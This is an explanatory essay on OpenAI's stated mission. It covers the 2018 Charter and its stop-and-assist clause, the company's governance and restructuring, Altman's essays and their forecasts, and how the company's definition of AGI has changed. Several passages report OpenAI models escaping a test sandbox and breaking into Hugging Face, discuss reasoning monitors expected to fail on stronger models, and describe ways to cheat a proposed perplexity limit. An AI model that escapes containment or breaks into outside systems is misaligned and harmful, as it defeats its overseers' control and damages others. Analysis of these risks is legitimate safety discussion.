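# OpenAI's case for AGI as its mission: the Charter, Sam Altman's essays and the changing definition of AGI

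## What did OpenAI promise in its 2018 Charter, and what remains of it?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Sam Altman, one of its founders, is its chief executive. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI with broad ability at roughly the human level or above, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across most fields.

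OpenAI's leaders have explained the mission in a series of public documents, from the Charter, a one-page statement of principles published in April 2018, through Altman's essays to the company's statements of 2026. Some critics regard these documents mainly as a story for raising money. To judge whether the critics are right, we need to know what the company promised and who could hold it to the promise.

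### From building AGI to ensuring its benefits

On an early version of its website, OpenAI said its mission was to "build safe AGI" and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In the 2018 Charter, it instead promises to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though OpenAI has since used other definitions, including one in a contract with Microsoft.

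The change matters because a company that exists to ensure a good outcome, rather than to build AGI itself, may not have failed if a competitor gets there first. How fully OpenAI accepted the change is less clear. When it announced a new for-profit arm in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would pursue its mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) observes that the company still sometimes describes its mission as building AGI.

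In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever explained why a good outcome from AGI needs ensuring. They compared an AGI to a "hyper-effective company", very productive when it works on the right goals and destructive when nobody checks it. They worried about a system pursuing goals that its operator had specified badly, about malicious people subverting it, and about an economy that grows out of control without improving anyone's life. They wanted to deal with these risks before AGI exists because powerful systems are hard to change once they are in use, and they gave the difficulty of adding security to the internet as an example. This is a good argument for starting safety work early, but it does not show that the people doing that work should also be building AGI.

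### The four headings

Sutskever told The Next Web that there was little precedent for an organisation trying to make the long-term effects of technology like AGI go well (*The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI tried to write down norms for this work under four headings.

The first is "Broadly distributed benefits". OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", though it does not say how much concentration is undue. It says its primary fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary, is to humanity. It also expects to need a great deal of money, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. The law offers a partial answer to the question of who may speak for humanity. According to the Delaware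 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in this case are all of humanity.

In the Charter's "Long-term safety" section, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting the rest of the field to adopt it. OpenAI does not specify how much research it will do or what share of its budget it will spend on it. The section also contains the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a suitable rival and start assisting it.

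The Charter's "Technical leadership" section supplies the step missing from Brockman and Sutskever's argument. OpenAI wrote that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It did not say whether a close second place would be enough.

In the Charter's "Cooperative orientation" section, OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, but the company already warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publication. OpenAI had also promised on its early website not to keep information private for private benefit, but it left that promise out of the Charter.

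OpenAI's promise to avoid a race is hard to reconcile with its promise to stay in front. It feared that the late stage of AGI development would become a contest with no time for precautions. But a laboratory stays in front by answering each advance of its rivals, and the rivals can reason the same way. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the obvious example. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between the two companies for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. By September 2026 OpenAI was itself asking for the race to slow, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The Charter's only answer to this tension is for OpenAI to lead early and give way late if another suitable developer is about to reach AGI.

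### Applying the stop-and-assist clause in late 2026

If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors then received little or nothing.

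The Charter gives no criteria for "value-aligned" and names no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to decide whether Anthropic qualifies today. Its conduct is some evidence of its view. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman backed him and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had also come near an agreement to test each other's models. It would be odd for OpenAI to do this with a company it thought reckless. Still, none of this amounts to a finding that Anthropic is value-aligned, and nobody can compel OpenAI to make one.

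"Close" is easier to argue about because the suggested trigger is numerical. It would be met if Anthropic had a more than 50% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would again do the estimating, but Altman has left himself little room for a low estimate. *Not For Private Gain* notes that he said in a recent interview that he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Anyone who accepts that forecast and still puts Anthropic's chance below 50% must think OpenAI is about two years ahead, which is hard to believe because the two companies compete at the front of the field. On Altman's timeline, the numerical condition therefore looks satisfied, though he may be using a looser standard than the Charter's definition, and the chance could be much lower on a stricter one.

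The phrase "before we do" probably releases OpenAI from the obligation. It could mean that the rival must come close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, in which case a company that believes it is ahead or level owes nothing. Or it could mean that the rival must come close before OpenAI has built AGI, in which case the obligation would apply even if the two companies were level. The first reading is grammatically more natural. But the fear behind the clause was of a race without time for precautions, and that danger is greatest when the competitors are level. OpenAI has given little public indication of how it regards the obligation.

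There is a legal obstacle too. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) shows that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the alleged agreement harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*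 (2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

If slowing down together invites a lawsuit, ceasing to compete would presumably invite a stronger one. Altman has not gone nearly that far. In the statement that Constantin (2026) covered in *Sam Altman*, he wrote that pacing is not stopping.

### Who can enforce the promises

In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders. A year later it decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, set at 100 for the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore take out at most $1 billion, and if the stake came to be worth $10 billion, the other $9 billion went to the nonprofit. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's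 "profit cap"* points out that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor instead of following a formula.

The new company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. A later operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

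The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) said this was because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and cited the board's responsibility to preserve the principles of the Charter. The board did not allege a breach of any particular clause. The remaining directors were Sutskever and three independents without equity, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever later testified, in a lawsuit that Musk brought against the company, that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also confirmed that the remaining directors held merger talks with Anthropic after the dismissal, according to a Reuters report republished by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The proposed merger resembled the one OpenAI had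 said in 2019 it was willing to make, but a leadership crisis prompted the talks, and no rival was on the verge of AGI.

Altman returned five days later, after employees protested. He and Bret Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that the new initial board consisted of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer for Microsoft. The old board had used its formal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out. The employees may have acted out of loyalty, because the board had explained its decision so thinly, or to protect the value of their equity. The episode does not show how much each motive mattered.

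OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to reconsider, it completed a different conversion on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated public mission, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The conversion removed the profit cap, so the investor in the example above now keeps the full $10 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, all in ordinary stock.

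In return, the Foundation gained money it can spend before AGI arrives. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. By December 2026 its assets stood at $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It also holds a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. But it gave up its claim to any value beyond what OpenAI owed investors and staff, which the cap had reserved for the nonprofit. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to produce "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe them, so this is a large concession for a company that promised broadly distributed benefits.

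The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still has substantial powers on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

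Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control of the business "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against him, since the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model. The reasons are not public, however, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the Foundation gave him only an observer's seat at the company. That made him one of two directors, out of 11, who sit only on the nonprofit's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

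Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to oversight. The coalition also could not tell whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led up to July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The Charter used to define the business's primary fiduciary obligation, but it now has less authority. The California agreement requires the company to publish it as a description of the principles it will use, and the Delaware conditions go slightly further by requiring the company to use them. In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain listed the stop-and-assist commitment among the things that survived the conversion, and nonprofit governance of AGI, once it exists, among the things that did not. In deciding whether to stand down for a rival, the directors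 must ignore the stockholders' losses only if the decision counts as a "safety and security" issue rather than a business one. OpenAI has not said publicly where the boundary lies.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The change is hardly reassuring, but it has attracted more alarm than it probably merits. The mission sentence in the Charter never contained the word, and the California agreement preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

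### Altman's principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), under Altman's name. It keeps the mission sentence and has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. "AGI" occurs 12 times in the Charter and twice in the new text, which is more than twice as long. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift from the long-term risks of AGI towards AI as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration.

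| Subject | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; aiding others to achieve this also counts | Same mission sentence; nothing about others' success |
| Power | Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power | Resist consolidation of power; make key decisions democratically, with AI labs not deciding alone |
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | No counterpart |
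| Safety | Do the research to make AGI safe and spread it through the field | Continue technical work on alignment; release models in steps; build defences across society |
| Rivals | Stop competing with a suitable project that comes close first, and assist it | Expect periods of collaboration before proceeding |
| Technical position | Be on the cutting edge | No such requirement; build huge amounts of AI infrastructure |
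| Openness | Provide public goods, including safety, policy and standards research | Be transparent about changes to the operating principles |

The new wording on power is firmer. In 2018 OpenAI promised only to avoid undue concentration of power, and Altman now writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions by themselves. The promises about prosperity and about giving users wide latitude in how they use the products are new. The new wording also drops the line on conflicts of interest, which is harder to explain away because the *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

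The stop-and-assist clause is absent. Altman instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before OpenAI proceeds further. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) This is broader than the 2018 clause in one respect, because it doesn't require a rival to be ahead or value-aligned. It also better fits the events of September 2026, when several companies of similar strength discussed slowing down together. But OpenAI has replaced a promise ("we commit") with a forecast ("we expect"), and it no longer offers to stop competing.

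Altman gives his reasons for changing the principles under "adaptability". He argues that the future is very unpredictable, so the company must be ready to revise its views as it learns, and he acknowledges that OpenAI has far more influence than it had a few years earlier. He recalls that the company was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adjust to each. He can also imagine having to trade some user empowerment for more resilience. These are sensible reasons for revising principles in general. But although Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, he does not mention the stop-and-assist clause or explain its omission.

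OpenAI has not formally withdrawn any part of the Charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found it still on the company's website, including the stop-and-assist clause, as the agreement with California requires. But in its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on the mission whether it is still committed to stop-and-assist, and what it has done to prepare for it.

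## How do Altman's essays argue for building AGI, and have their claims held up?

The Charter describes how OpenAI would behave while working toward AGI, but hardly explains why anyone should build it. Altman gave his reasons in three essays between February 2023 and February 2025. The first is mostly about safety. The later two are mostly about what more computing power and money will bring, and they contain forecasts that we can now begin to check.

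### The case for gradual deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman argues that AGI could bring abundance and new scientific knowledge, but also misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. He says OpenAI will act as if these risks are existential. Because the upside is so great, he thinks it neither possible nor desirable for society to stop development forever. He wants it to proceed gradually, through a series of increasingly powerful systems instead of one sudden leap, so that people have time to adapt the economy, write regulations and decide what they want while mistakes still do little harm. Since most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, he would rather learn from real use than plan without it, and he concludes that OpenAI should continue with iterative deployment.

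The weak point of this argument is the word "forever". The argument gives no reason to reject a pause of ten or twenty years, which would leave most of the upside intact. Releasing models one after another also doesn't make the transition gradual if each comes soon after the last.

The blogger Scott Alexander pressed this second point in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing a superb statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while it goes on pumping oil. Alexander argued that even though early chatbots, unlike oil, did almost no harm, releasing them used up time. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty (though he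 suspected the forecasters had overreacted). He thought a company that wanted society to adapt in steps would release a model and wait until people had absorbed it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

Alexander constructed the best reply on OpenAI's behalf. Researchers learn more about alignment from strong models than from weak ones, so a careful company with a two-year lead should keep it and use the extra time just before models become dangerous. This only works if the lead lasts, which Alexander doubted because rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months. He has been proved right, since OpenAI has no two-year lead over Anthropic today.

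Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, commented on a draft Altman shared with him. He liked a good deal of it, including the stop-and-assist clause and the cap on investors' returns. But he did not think experience with weak systems would help much with the problems humanity has only one chance to get right, and he expected sharp changes that continuous deployment would not smooth out. He also thought AI capabilities were so far ahead of alignment research that researchers would have years of work to do even if capabilities stopped advancing that day. By his account, Altman adjusted some of the wording without engaging much with the arguments.

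In Altman's defence, nobody can study how real systems fail until some exist, and such failures have changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But there is now evidence for Soares's view as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 that he expects the main current methods of checking alignment to degrade further as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One of these methods is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If this works on weaker models but fails on stronger ones, part of what OpenAI learned from deployment does not apply to the systems that matter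 most.

### Audits, compute limits and the safety ratio

Three statements in the 2023 essay are specific enough for an outsider to check. Altman thought it important that developers submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said OpenAI would give more detail later that year. Alexander guessed that this referred to ARC Evals, a new group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. The group tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and OpenAI has given outside testers early access to several models since. This testing falls short of an audit because OpenAI decides what the testers see and they cannot delay a release. In September 2026 Altman was still promising to match a commitment on evaluators that Anthropic had made, so OpenAI has at best partly kept its 2023 promise.

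Altman wrote only that it "may be important" for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models, which doesn't commit any developer to a limit. Under its April 2026 principles, OpenAI intends to build huge amounts of infrastructure, and in November 2026 Pachocki was still asking the industry for a first common limit.

Altman also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. He gave no unit for either quantity, so nobody can calculate the ratio, but the available signs are poor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own measurements show a remarkable acceleration in capabilities over the past year or so. Pachocki expects the tools for checking alignment to get worse. OpenAI may have made safety advances that these signs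 miss, but with capabilities accelerating and monitoring expected to weaken, it would find it hard to argue that the ratio is rising.

### "A few thousand days"

*The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) is much more optimistic than the previous essay. Altman attributes AI's progress to the success of deep learning (training large networks of simple computing units on data), its predictable improvement with scale, and the growing resources people devoted to it. The predictability matters most to his argument because, if it continues, anyone with enough chips and energy can buy further progress. He thinks it possible that superintelligence will arrive in "a few thousand days", and although it may take longer, he is confident that it will arrive.

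From the essay's publication on 23 September 2024, 2,000 days run to March 2030, 3,000 to December 2032 and 5,000 to June 2038. Siegler's *An AI Call to Arms* notes that anything under 10,000 days might qualify, which extends the period to 2052, and that Altman's caveat that it may take longer removes even that deadline. The forecast is therefore not yet due and would be very hard to refute. OpenAI's later planning suggests that Altman has not become more cautious about dates. In June 2026 the company's leaders thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

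Altman's practical request in the essay is for infrastructure. Without enough of it, he warned, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and "mostly a tool for rich people". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) cited this passage as his admission of a distribution problem. Fast Company Middle East thought it more likely that AI would concentrate intelligence among the few with the resources and skill to apply it. Altman is surely right that scarce computing would be expensive, but plentiful computing can still have very few owners. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* takes its title from his later description of how AI would be sold. Metering doesn't have to exclude anyone, as electricity shows, but customers with only one or two suppliers have little influence over the price.

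### The arithmetic of *Three Observations*

In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman turned the case for building AGI into economics. His observations are these:

1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

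He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

Taken alone, the logarithm is bad news for investors. Write *I* = log₁₀ *R*, where *I* is intelligence and *R* is resources. Each time *I* rises by one step, *R* must grow tenfold. If one step takes $100 million, the next takes $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion, and each brings the same gain in intelligence. (This holds the price of computing constant. In practice chips and algorithms improve, so the bill rises more slowly.)

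Whether the spending pays off depends on how fast value grows. If value doubles with every step, it grows exponentially, but still far too slowly, because ten times the money buys only twice the value. More generally, if each step multiplies value by *v*, value grows in proportion to *R* raised to the power log₁₀ *v*. The return on each dollar falls if *v* is below 10, stays level at 10, and rises above 10. Super-exponential growth means that *v* itself keeps rising, so it eventually passes 10.

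The conclusion thus rests on the claim about value, for which Altman offers no data. Even if he is right about the shape of the curve, it shows only that *v* will pass 10 sooner or later. A claim about the near future needs evidence that *v* has already passed 10 or is about to. Value to society also differs from value to whoever pays. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. If AI's gains spread the same way, the public would benefit, but the investor who financed the $10 billion step might capture little of the value.

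### Falling prices

Altman's claim about prices has held up much better. He said AI prices were falling tenfold a year. By comparison, he put Moore's law, the historic rate of improvement in computer chips, at a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tested his claim for the research group Epoch AI by calculating the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. After two years, a $100 task would cost about $40 at the pace of Moore's law, $1 at Altman's rate and 59 cents at Epoch's.

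The rate varied widely around this average. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a level of performance first appeared, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and some of the decline may come from companies selling at a loss. But more than a year and a half after Altman wrote, his tenfold figure looks slightly low, if anything.

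His example is much less reliable. He wrote that the price per token (the fragment of text companies charge by) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* gives the 2023 prices, and DailyAI's *OpenAI releases "GPT-4o mini," a high-performance, super-low cost-model* (2024) gives those for July 2024.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fall from GPT-4 |
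|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (standard version, early 2023) | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o (July 2024) | $5 | $15 | 6-fold and 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold and 100-fold |

The list price of GPT-4o had fallen four- to sixfold, nowhere near 150-fold. Altman's number fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so he probably had that one in mind and gave the wrong name. The substitution is not absurd, since users preferred the mini model's chat answers to GPT-4's, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). For the model he actually named, the list price fell only three- to fourfold a year. (GPT-4o was also a better model than GPT-4, so the price of a fixed level of ability fell by more than that.)

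Falling prices are also much of Altman's answer to inequality. The Decoder's *Unlimited genius for all* criticised him for passing over questions of justice and distribution. This is a little unfair, because he does write that the balance between capital and labour could go wrong, and he floats the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". But he also suspects that relentlessly driving down the price might be enough. If a given ability really costs a hundredth as much after two years, the rich mainly get a head start. A two-year delay is tolerable for a school pupil who wants a tutor, but it could be decisive for a small company whose attackers can already afford the newest model.

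### The junior software engineer

Altman's most concrete forecast in 2025 was about software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He asked readers to imagine a million agents that could each eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks that take up to a couple of days. They would need a lot of supervision, would be surprisingly bad at some things, and would not have the biggest new ideas.

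Altman was too modest about AI's ability to produce new ideas. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that the proof had sent the world of mathematics into disarray. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, more than an engineer writes in a couple of days. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can verify each step, so the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do in ordinary office work.

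A million agents now also looks like a small number. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that an Epoch AI report put the number that could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, though that is an upper bound and assumes that the agents run on cheap models. Stewart also notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring, which suggests that its own engineers find the agents worth paying for. Altman was right that agents would need supervision, as the escape from the sandbox showed, but the escape was a more serious failure than he had described. He had compared agents to a junior colleague who is bad at some tasks, and had not mentioned that they might escape.

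### From slowing at critical moments to limits on superintelligence

In 2023 Altman wrote that a slower takeoff, or transition from AGI to much stronger systems, would be easier to make safe. He thought developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". He later put less emphasis on slowing down. In 2024 he asked for more chips and energy, and in 2025 he favoured leaning towards empowering individuals as AGI approached, though he acknowledged that some safety limits would be unpopular.

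The idea of a coordinated slowdown returned in June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Yet the first of the plan's three goals is to build an automated AI researcher. The others are to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so they were proposing to build a means of speeding up AI development alongside a means of slowing it. They argued that alignment is a hard research problem and that human researchers need AI help to make enough progress on it. That may well be true, but an automated researcher can work on capabilities just as readily, and they did not say how they would divide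 its time. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* restated the goal to include finding ways for people to stay in the loop as AI improves itself.

Altman made his strongest call for limits on AI on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Greg Brockman, now the company's president. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that nobody pass a threshold without showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In 2023, Altman had feared a misaligned superintelligence or one in the hands of an autocratic regime. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI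 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, he and Brockman now argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

They backed perplexity as a yardstick, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better models score lower. Its advantage over the compute limits of 2023 is that it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration came from algorithmic efficiency gains.

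The proposal also has flaws. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this with a shared set of test texts, but they raise harder problems. A developer could cheat by building a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but be almost as capable. The limit would also apply only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later training might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Finally, unused algorithmic improvements would accumulate, so any developer who broke the limit could leap ahead. Alexander had described a similar danger in 2023, as a reason OpenAI might give for doing research quickly. Larsen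 and colleagues still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

OpenAI has not named that third party. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie or what would happen to a developer who ignored it, only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right for now, because a limit cannot restrain developers until it has a number. But OpenAI has also taken action, as Pachocki published the company's perplexity scores, which show competitors where it stands.

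Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Hours before their statement appeared, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A longer delay might well make Anthropic lose its position, so OpenAI's case for shared rules still holds, but Anthropic began this short one without waiting for its rivals to agree.

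## What has OpenAI meant by AGI, and why did the definition matter?

Altman and Brockman want limits on AI that far exceeds human ability, but OpenAI has never settled what counts as human-level AI. Its leaders have described AGI in at least six ways since 2018. For almost seven years, the definition also mattered commercially, because Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

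| Date | Where | What OpenAI said about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | AI systems "generally smarter than humans" |
| July 2024 | A scale shown to staff | Five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation |
| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | "A weakly defined term": roughly, a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields |
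| August 2025 | Altman on CNBC | "Not a super useful term" |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki's plan | "A personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, with no definition |

### How the meaning changed

The Charter's definition is the strictest of these and the easiest to test. To qualify, a system has to work largely on its own and outperform people at most of the work they get paid for. The definition doesn't exempt physical work, so an AI that could do every office job but couldn't nurse a patient or fix a roof might not qualify. Journalists tend to soften it. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out manual labour and lets a system qualify by only matching people.

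In 2023 Altman defined AGI by intelligence instead of work. His phrase "generally smarter than humans" specifies no level of autonomy and no measure, so a system that gave brilliant answers but couldn't finish a project might qualify. OpenAI never chose between this definition and the Charter's. When the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Constantin (2026) cited the 2023 definition as OpenAI's own in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A day later, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) cited the Charter's definition.

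Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported that OpenAI presented a scale instead of a threshold at a staff meeting in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. According to the Bloomberg text that the blog AI in Higher Ed (2024) reposted, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent can spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI placed itself at level one and said it was about to reach level two.

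The names of the five levels don't show where AGI begins. The Decoder matched the Charter's definition to level five, though a system could outperform individual workers at most jobs and still be unable to run an organisation. In January 2025, the news site PYMNTS quoted Altman as saying that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people. He hoped the scale would show more about progress than a yes-or-no test for AGI could.

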